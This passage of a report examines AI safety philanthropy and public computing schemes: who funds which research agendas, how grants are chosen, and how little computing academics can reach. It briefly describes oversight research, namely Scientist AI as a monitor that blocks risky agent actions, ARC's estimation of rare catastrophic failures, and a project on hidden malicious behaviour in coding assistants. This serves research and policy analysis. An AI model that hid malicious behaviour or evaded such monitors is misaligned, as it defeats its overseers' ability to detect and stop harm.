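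Funders also draw on a small pool of advisers, and it is hard to find people who understand an unusual agenda and have no stake in it. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped judge a 2025 round in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded MIRI $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from a different group of judges, so the two may well have recused themselves.

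Many donors also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences, and the AI safety funder now called Macroscopic. Coefficient has its own AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a charity that buys malaria nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

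More such money is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026. The technology news site TNW cites an estimate that the foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy of all kinds.

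This wealth could shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter guessed the chance was above 10%. If that happened, donors would have less to give just as companies were cutting their own research.

### How the main funders choose

The sums below come from the bulletin, except for those of the Alignment Project, which the British government runs.

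| Funder | Money for AI safety | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million in 2025, perhaps $1 billion in 2026 | Staff, mostly through their own research, with some open calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, perhaps $30 million in 2026 | Several recommenders, then Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025, perhaps $20 million in 2026 | The foundation, through calls for academic research |
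| Long-Term Future Fund | Roughly $3 million a year | The fund, from open applications |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in its first round | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |

Coefficient's technical grants used to be much smaller than its total suggests. It spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held Coefficient back and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

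In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months. Staff and technical advisers drew up a list of research areas, mostly on the behaviour and inner workings of current language models, with some room for theory. Naming topics draws researchers to them, as the energy grants showed, so the advisers' preferences probably mattered more than they would have in a call without a list.

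The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to preserve disagreement among its recommenders. Its 2025 round had twelve, with six in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. Each estimated the value of giving successive amounts of money to each applicant. A recommender might, for example, value a small group's first $100,000 highly and its next $100,000 very little. Tallinn stated in a similar way how much he wanted to rely on each recommender. A program then calculated the grants, which he could adjust.

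The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants. The three Freedom Track recommenders directed $14.0 million, almost as much as the six in the Main Track. Twenty-eight of the grants, worth $4.5 million in total, included no Main Track money. PIBBSS, which applies ideas from the study of biological and social systems to alignment, got $12,000 from the Main Track and about $1 million from the Freedom Track. These gaps probably exaggerate how much the recommenders disagreed, because they have less reason to fund a group whose needs another recommender has already met.

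$994,000 of PIBBSS's award was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Such pledges made up 28% of the round, and applicants who accepted them scored better in the program's calculation. The pledges encourage groups to find more supporters, which makes them less dependent on Tallinn, but a group whose approach no other donor believes in might never receive the money.

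The Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. *A qualitative case for LTFF* argues that somebody has to assess early-stage researchers who work outside major institutions. Like CIFAR, the fund can support people who already favour a neglected approach, but it is in transition and may pay late. Schmidt Sciences prefers to fund academics. Its 2025 programme made 27 grants, but most of its other AI funding aims to make AI more useful or capable.

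The Alignment Project pools £27 million of public, charitable and company money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR and ARIA. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, and 60 received funding.

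The Novo Nordisk Foundation's panels gave novel proposals lower scores after discussing them, and the Alignment Project's moderation board could have done the same. But seven out of eight applicants had already been rejected, so the first sift mattered more. Its criteria included innovation, feasibility and the strength of the team.

The winners bring in methods that AI companies seldom use. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and forget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* also covers cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science.

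In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said applications for a second round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### What became of four unusual agendas

MIRI spent years on the mathematics of agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. Standard theories of rational choice assume that an agent has unlimited time to think and stands outside the world it acts on. Neither is true of a real machine, which would have to reason about facts it could calculate but hasn't yet. Before working out the trillionth digit of pi, for example, it should give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning such probabilities consistently, but it is far too slow for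 practical use.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years despite strong doubts about this research, partly because one outside machine learning expert had been very impressed by logical induction. A funder that averaged its reviewers' opinions might have declined. By 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it turned to policy and public communication. Its $1.6 million from Tallinn in 2025 therefore probably paid for little mathematics, but a programme led by Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, received $593,000 in the same round.

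No leading company is known to train its models with MIRI's mathematics, but AI companies now write about "corrigibility", a term MIRI popularised for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

Yoshua Bengio, a researcher in CIFAR's neural network programme, founded LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Companies increasingly sell agents that act for their users, but Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Someone could ask it how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, then block the action if the risk was too high.

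The Alignment Project supports a version in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to be as little like an agent as possible. Another part tracks where information came from, which should help the system separate facts from opinions.

LawZero began with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project's contribution was comparatively small, since its grants were at most £1 million. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, as does Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. Donors are funding Scientist AI even though firms neglect it, but it is too early to judge the results. Companies have little reason to stop selling agents, but they might well adopt a cheap, reliable way of checking them.

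The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, 10,000 random tests have a 0.001% chance of revealing it. ARC wants to estimate the risk by studying the network itself. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 30,000. If nothing suggests a link between the signals, the best guess is that both are on for about one input in 900 million. If researchers then find that one signal tends to switch on the other, they raise the estimate. ARC is trying to turn this kind of reasoning into mathematics that a computer could apply to a large network.

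Open Philanthropy was one of ARC's early donors. ARC's theoretical work has not yet produced a tool that companies use on their leading models. ARC's clearest effect on companies came from a side project, a team it set up to test models for dangerous abilities. That team became independent in 2023 as METR, and the leading companies use its evaluations. Tallinn's 2025 round gave METR $548,000. Donors who supported ARC for its theory therefore also helped start a more practical project, which nobody could have predicted from the original proposal.

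Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, takes his ideas from neuroscience. He thinks that particular circuits in the human brain give rise to social and moral feelings, and that engineers might build something similar into an AI if they understood those circuits. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, hired him in 2022. His agenda applies to a kind of learning system that nobody has invented yet, so companies couldn't adopt it now. The agenda resembles the alternative technology in Acemoglu's model, which earns nothing unless the whole field switches.

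### Sorting grants by agenda

These four cases can't show how donors spend most of their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes most of the awards in a round, so the table can group them by each recipient's main work. About $29 million of the $34.3 million it awarded in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and much of that paid for policy and advocacy.

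| Type of work | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of agents and concepts | Eight grants, including Eisenstat's programme and John Wentworth | $1.8 million | 5% |
| Theory that borrows from other fields | PIBBSS, ACS Research, Timaeus, Topos Institute | $2.2 million | 6% |
| Tests and experiments on current models | Palisade, FAR.AI, METR, Center for AI Safety, a University of Toronto group | $3.0 million | 9% |
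| MIRI | | $1.6 million | 5% |
| Everything else | Policy, advocacy, forecasting, training, biosecurity and projects that are hard to place | $25.7 million | 75% |

If only the first three rows count as technical research, 57% of that money went to theory. The fund appears to give theory several times as much weight as other researchers and funders do. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey by Arb Research, sorts papers and other outputs into dozens of agendas. Its lists total about 770 entries, of which 8% are theory and another 2% are designs meant to be safe from the start, such as Scientist AI. Interpretability accounts for 26% and evaluations for 24%.

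A direct comparison with companies isn't possible, because the review lists 54 outputs from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta without dividing them by agenda. But it roughly estimates that more than 500 people across most of the leading companies train models by adjusting what the models produce, an approach at the opposite end of the field from MIRI's mathematics.

Theory's 57% share of the fund's grants also depends on how a few grantees are classified. PIBBSS and ACS Research do some work on current models, and counting both as current-model work cuts theory's share to 33%. Palisade makes demonstrations partly meant to warn the public, and leaving it out raises the share to 68%. Funding and paper counts also aren't directly comparable, since a theorist may publish far less often than a team testing chatbots.

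The review has several weaknesses. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and they warn in *Methodology* that they mostly capture work that is easy to write up. The same output can appear under several agendas. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, reported that the titles of all three outputs in the company's entry seemed to be invented. Coefficient, the largest donor, also paid for the review, which is one of the main sources on what donors neglect.

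Other evidence also suggests that theory's share of the field has shrunk. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists events in the field's history, and the share concerning foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Theory may still have grown in absolute terms. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people in technical safety organisations has grown by 21% a year. At that rate, a field becomes about 17 times larger in 15 years, so an approach whose share fell from 67% to 6% would still be about 1.5 times its original size.

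The fund's three technical research rows total about $7 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in the same year. A portfolio of that size can't change the overall mix much, even if it is very unusual. A similar count of Coefficient's 226 listed grants would be far more informative.

### Whether donors follow the companies

Some critics think AI companies influence donors in ways that go beyond shared tastes. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* discusses what happens when an AI company's staff become the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. People also move between donor organisations and AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's models.

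Tallinn, who holds shares in Anthropic, gave $371,000 in his 2025 round to AI Lab Watch, which monitors companies' safety practices, and $251,000 to OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers. He has also funded MIRI, which wants companies to stop trying to build superhuman AI. The available grants therefore don't suggest that donors are simply protecting their investments.

More plausibly, donors and companies favor the same research. Critics of Coefficient complain that it underfunds theory, and that its size makes other donors assume technical research is well funded. Talented people who would rather work on theory then work on current models because more jobs are available there.

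Defenders of this research reply that it gives better feedback than theoretical work. Someone who thinks a training method makes models more honest can test the idea within weeks and drop it if it fails, while a theorist can spend years on a definition before anyone knows whether it describes a real machine. Checking the theorist's proofs by computer can show that they are correct, but not whether they matter. MIRI's history partly supports this argument, because its researchers produced respected mathematics and its leaders still gave up on the strategy.

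Experiments that give quick feedback attract companies, so a donor who pays for them may add little. The donor adds more by paying for tests that a company would find embarrassing, or for methods that every company could copy. Work on current models may also become outdated quickly. Many techniques for inspecting a network depend on how today's networks represent information, and could become useless if a different kind of AI replaced those networks. That possibility is a reason to keep some theorists employed, though it doesn't determine how many.

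The size of the largest donor may matter as much as its opinions. If Coefficient gives away $1 billion in 2026 with the 70 AI safety staff listed in the bulletin, that is about $14 million per staff member. Wentworth, who works on how minds form concepts, received $258,000 in Tallinn's round. To give away $14 million in grants of that size, a staff member would have to find and assess about 55 people like him. This would take far longer than choosing a few large organisations, which tend to work on established agendas.

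Smaller funders can do that work. In 2025 Coefficient made 226 grants with its $400 million, while Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers decide independently, made 234 with $6 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both now funding Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year and expects to give away $20 million in 2026.

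## Science agencies and public computing for academic AI research

A philanthropic grant for theoretical work needs to cover little more than a salary, but showing that a rival to the transformer works in large models also requires chips that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Governments have started to lend researchers such equipment, partly in the hope that they will try ideas that firms neglect. The loans can only help approaches held back by a shortage of computing, and their effect depends heavily on which researchers receive them.

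### What academics can afford to try

University researchers typically work with about four graphics chips (GPUs). In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of whom could use that many for only days at a time, and 85% of whom had no budget to rent cloud computers. Only 17% pre-trained models, which means training them from scratch on a large body of data, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

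The survey was small and spread by word of mouth, but studies with larger samples had similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in papers from 2022 to 2024. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers on language processing. The median hardware in 2025 was about as powerful as four A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Both samples include company papers, and many authors didn't disclose their hardware.

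The shortage matters most to researchers with new model designs. In Hao and colleagues' data, papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than papers on adapting or running existing models, while differences between subject areas were mostly small.

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long pre-training would take on university equipment by timing a few steps and extrapolating. Pythia-1B, an openly documented transformer with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With better software settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on four A100s or 32 days on eight H100s.

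So a patient student can test a new design at a billion parameters but not at seven billion. One run is also rarely enough, and the comparison of modernised recurrent networks with transformers took 672 runs. Small tests alone could miss an advantage that grows with model size, as the transformer's did.

Other neglected approaches need far less computing power. A mathematician studying idealised agents can work with a whiteboard, and many proofs about software need only an ordinary computer and access to someone else's AI model. Influential work doesn't require expensive hardware. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020–2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total computing capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times more capacity was associated with a citation rank only 3.5 percentile points higher.

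That result is reassuring about the research people chose to do, but researchers choose questions they have the resources to answer. A study of published papers leaves out experiments that nobody attempted. Most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey said they would run more computationally intensive experiments if they had the hardware.

### The American and British schemes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government-funded supercomputers, along with cloud credits, models and software from companies. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), applicants must work in the United States, usually at a university or nonprofit, and their project must involve AI. They submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at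 least two reviewers assess. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the chosen projects to machines. Researchers have 12 months to use their allocation and must make the results openly available.

The pilot's capacity has always been modest. CSET estimated in 2024 that its machines were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, but 87.5% of that came from Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October. The list Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 includes 1,360 H100-class chips, plus older ones. NAIRR users share many of these machines with other scientists.

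The main machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100 chips, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The scheme's Cambridge machine was Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, but the government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith instead. Academics, other public researchers and small and medium-sized companies can apply for access. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the scheme's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

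CSET reports that Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The table compares the public machines with that plan.

| Machines | H100-class chips | Share of Meta's plan |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, January 2026 | 1,360 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,444 | 1.6% |
| Swiss universities' shared system | 10,000 | 2.9% |
| Meta's plan for the end of 2024 | 350,000 | 100% |

The Swiss figure comes from Khandelwal and colleagues, who checked a respondent's report of chips that universities there would soon receive. Meta's chips also serve its customers, so the gap in research computing is smaller than the table suggests. But the table compares recent public machines with Meta's plans from two years ago. Twenty machines the size of Isambard would have less than a third of the chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024.

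Researchers using public machines can't compete with companies at training the largest models, but they can run many tests of new designs. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take about 6,100 GPU hours on H100s (a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* describes a British call in 2026 that offered each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours. The smallest award would cover about eight such runs and the largest about 228, far more computing than four chips can provide in a few days.

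The European Union is building AI Factories around its public supercomputers to serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs, which local governments, universities, companies and donors will run together.

NAIRR's future is less settled. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate suppliers, but most of the chips will have to be funded from other budgets. Congress has yet to establish NAIRR in law, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced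 a bill in 2026 to do so.

### What researchers have done with the machines

By April 2025 the NAIRR pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*), a much higher success rate than that of NSF grant proposals. By September 2026 about 900 research teams and educators had used the pilot.

It is hard to tell how many of them worked on neglected approaches. NSF has charted NAIRR allocations by scientific field, which doesn't distinguish a new kind of model from a standard one applied to a new subject. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports an early survey of how people hoped to use NAIRR, in which 29% of the answers were about applying AI to a field and 22% were about research on AI itself.

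The projects that NSF chooses to publicise offer another clue. Antypas's 2025 presentation and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describe eight between them.

| Type of project | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applying AI to another field | 3 | Identifying farm pests, planning cancer treatment, tracking wildfires |
| Security, reliability and interpretability | 4 | Hidden malicious behaviour in coding assistants, the inner workings of large language models |
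| Testing what models can do | 1 | Untying simulated knots |
| New designs for AI systems | 0 | |

Half of the eight showcase projects concern security, reliability or interpretability, subjects on which a company has less reason to publish embarrassing results. Eight projects out of hundreds are a poor sample, however, and officials may prefer to showcase ones that a member of Congress would understand. The first 35 projects, which the government announced in May 2024, covered a similar mix of subjects. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions language model safety, privacy, permafrost, aquatic science and medical images.

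NAIRR's priorities have since moved towards scientific applications. In 2024 its list of subject areas began with AI "safety, reliability, security, and privacy", according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The 2026 list no longer uses the word "safety", though it still includes interpretability, security and trust. Most of the other items are about using AI to speed up science. British calls have also shifted towards scientific applications. The 2026 call for AI in science covered materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technologies, though a more general AI call ran alongside it.

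No published evaluation appears to have tested whether either scheme changed what academics study or made their work more novel. Official reports count the projects, students and states involved. *After the Award* (2026), a study of how academics and nonprofits get access to advanced AI, warns that a scheme may count credits as access even if the researcher never manages to use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence about which policies would narrow the research gap between rich and poor institutions.

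### Fewer grants to go with the chips

A supercomputer allocation doesn't pay a student's salary. The British calls offer no money, and Antypas reports that NAIRR's researchers already have funding from 11 federal agencies and from foundations. Peer reviewers have therefore often judged a project before it gets computing time, and a researcher whose approach grant panels dislike may have nobody to run the experiments.

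Those grants have become harder to win. NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. These figures cover all of NSF's subjects, not just AI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), which reports them, concludes that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. But NSF would also make fewer new grants if it paid for more years of each one in advance, so the average project may not have grown as much as the figures imply.

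Either way, fewer researchers can start something new. Oxley found that panels with little money tend to look for reasons to reject, so those who apply have more reason to be careful. The proposed 54% cut to NSF's budget would make this much worse if Congress approved it.

Research spending in computer science has also become more concentrated. Allen and Taufer found that in the latest year, spending by US university departments at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. NSF has also stopped taking applications to a programme that helped new computing faculty outside the leading research universities. These changes do not necessarily mean less variety in approaches, since Klinger and colleagues' data show that several famous universities had unusually narrow interests. But new faculty at less prominent universities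 may have fewer ways to pursue an idea that their field has dropped.

NSF spends more than $700 million a year on AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence*. Some of this pays for research institutes on subjects that companies have little reason to study. One of them, TRAILS, began in 2023 with $20 million from NSF and the US standards agency to study how the public can take part in developing AI. In July 2025, TRAILS awarded seven grants of $50,000 to $150,000, according to UMIACS (2025).

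The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* used a random sample of grants to estimate that 10–15% of AI funding from NSF's computing directorate in 2018–2022 went to trustworthy AI, which includes interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness. The same share of all NSF's AI spending today would be at least $70–105 million a year. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million to AI safety, which only partly overlaps with trustworthy AI.

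### Whether free computing widens the field

Supporters of public computing argue that the shortage of academic computing narrows the range of research. The task force that designed NAIRR wrote, as quoted in CSET's analysis, that unequal access limits "the breadth of ideas incorporated into AI innovations". NSF says NAIRR supports early, risky work long before it is commercially viable.

Company computers are an imperfect substitute for public ones, even when academics can get access to them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, notes that researchers can't always publish the work they do on a company's machines. Academics who pay to query a commercial model can't inspect or alter its internals, which rules out much interpretability research.

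Khandelwal and colleagues also give an example of what a field may lose when few people can afford controlled experiments. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match pictures with captions, and researchers at first credited its success mainly to that training method. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that they had given the method too much credit. In the meantime the field may have settled on it too early. (The team that ran those experiments worked at Google, so companies do sometimes check such things themselves.)

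Sceptics worry that free computing mostly helps researchers do more of what companies already do. A simple cost comparison partly supports this worry. Suppose a language-model project and a formal verification project each cost $100,000 in salaries, but the first needs $100,000 of computing and the second only $5,000. If the government provides the computing, the researcher's cost falls by half for the language-model project and by about 5% for the verification project. An undecided researcher then has more reason to choose the language-model project. In Chen and colleagues' data, the topics that used the most powerful hardware included language modelling, AI agents and models that write code.

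Public grants already support much mainstream work. Only about 15% of the foundation-model papers in Hao and colleagues' data named a type of funder, but 85% of those had government funding. Switzerland's large public computing system helped produce Apertus, a model that uses the mainstream transformer architecture.

However, the same subsidy helps the neglected approaches that need the most computing. New kinds of recurrent network, for example, compete directly with transformers, and their supporters need to test them at large scale. Free computing could therefore make the field more or less diverse, depending on which projects get it.

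The second complaint is that these schemes subsidise the companies that sell chips and cloud services. The British scheme's official partners include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE. NAIRR has more than 25 private partners, and companies supplied the resources for 172 of the first 438 matches it made with research projects. The companies donate these resources, so they are initially subsidising the researchers. They may gain later if students who learned on their products go on to buy them.

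Relying on gifts has drawbacks. By January 2026, the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were paused, according to Dahan and colleagues' list. Some companies also offer "deep partnerships", in which they set the topics and collaborate on selected projects. However, NAIRR lets applicants who want only government machines hide their proposals from the companies, which protects researchers whose ideas might threaten a supplier's business.

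### Rules that would favour variety

NAIRR's reviewers look for projects that are feasible, ready to start and likely to make near-term progress. Dahan and colleagues list failing to show experience at a similar scale as a common mistake. These are sensible rules for avoiding waste on a busy machine, but they favour transformers, which thousands of people have trained on many chips at once. Perhaps nobody has trained a new design that way. The emphasis on feasibility that counts against unusual ideas in grant proposals may therefore also count against them when researchers ask for computing.

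Small trial awards reduce this problem. NAIRR now offers start-up projects of up to three months on a single machine, with a decision within two weeks, so applicants can collect the evidence needed for a larger request. Britain's scheme works similarly for companies and others seeking larger awards on its Innovator route. Startup Mag reports that the government expects these applicants to have used the machines before, and treats the first month as a test if they haven't. Like other staged funding, trial awards can fail if the first stage is too small to show what a design can do.

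ACCESS, an older NSF programme, takes projects from any field with any source of funding. A graduate student can lead a project, and small requests get quick approval. Even so, Allen and Taufer report that leading research universities accounted for 71% of the users of NSF's national machines between 2014 and 2023, and about three-quarters of the computing time. Open rules did not spread use evenly across institutions, and nobody seems to have checked whether they spread it across research approaches.

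Reserving computing time for named approaches would be more direct. The energy grants that Popp and colleagues studied suggest that researchers move towards a topic when a funder specifies it, though those grants provided money rather than computing time. Agencies could also reserve time on unusual chips, since NAIRR already offers machines from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. A method that runs badly on Nvidia's chips might do better on one of these, although their makers designed them mainly for neural networks too.

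Award size also matters. One of Britain's largest awards, at 1.4 million GPU hours, used as much computing time as 28 of the smallest would. The large award might train a respectable national language model, while 28 small ones would let 28 teams each compare their design with a transformer at several sizes. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if it ran continuously. Reserving 5% of that for approaches that firms neglect would support 47 such teams, and the scheme could draw lots if more than 47 qualified. Tracking both the teams that won the draw and those that lost would then provide the missing evidence on whether public computing changes what academics study.
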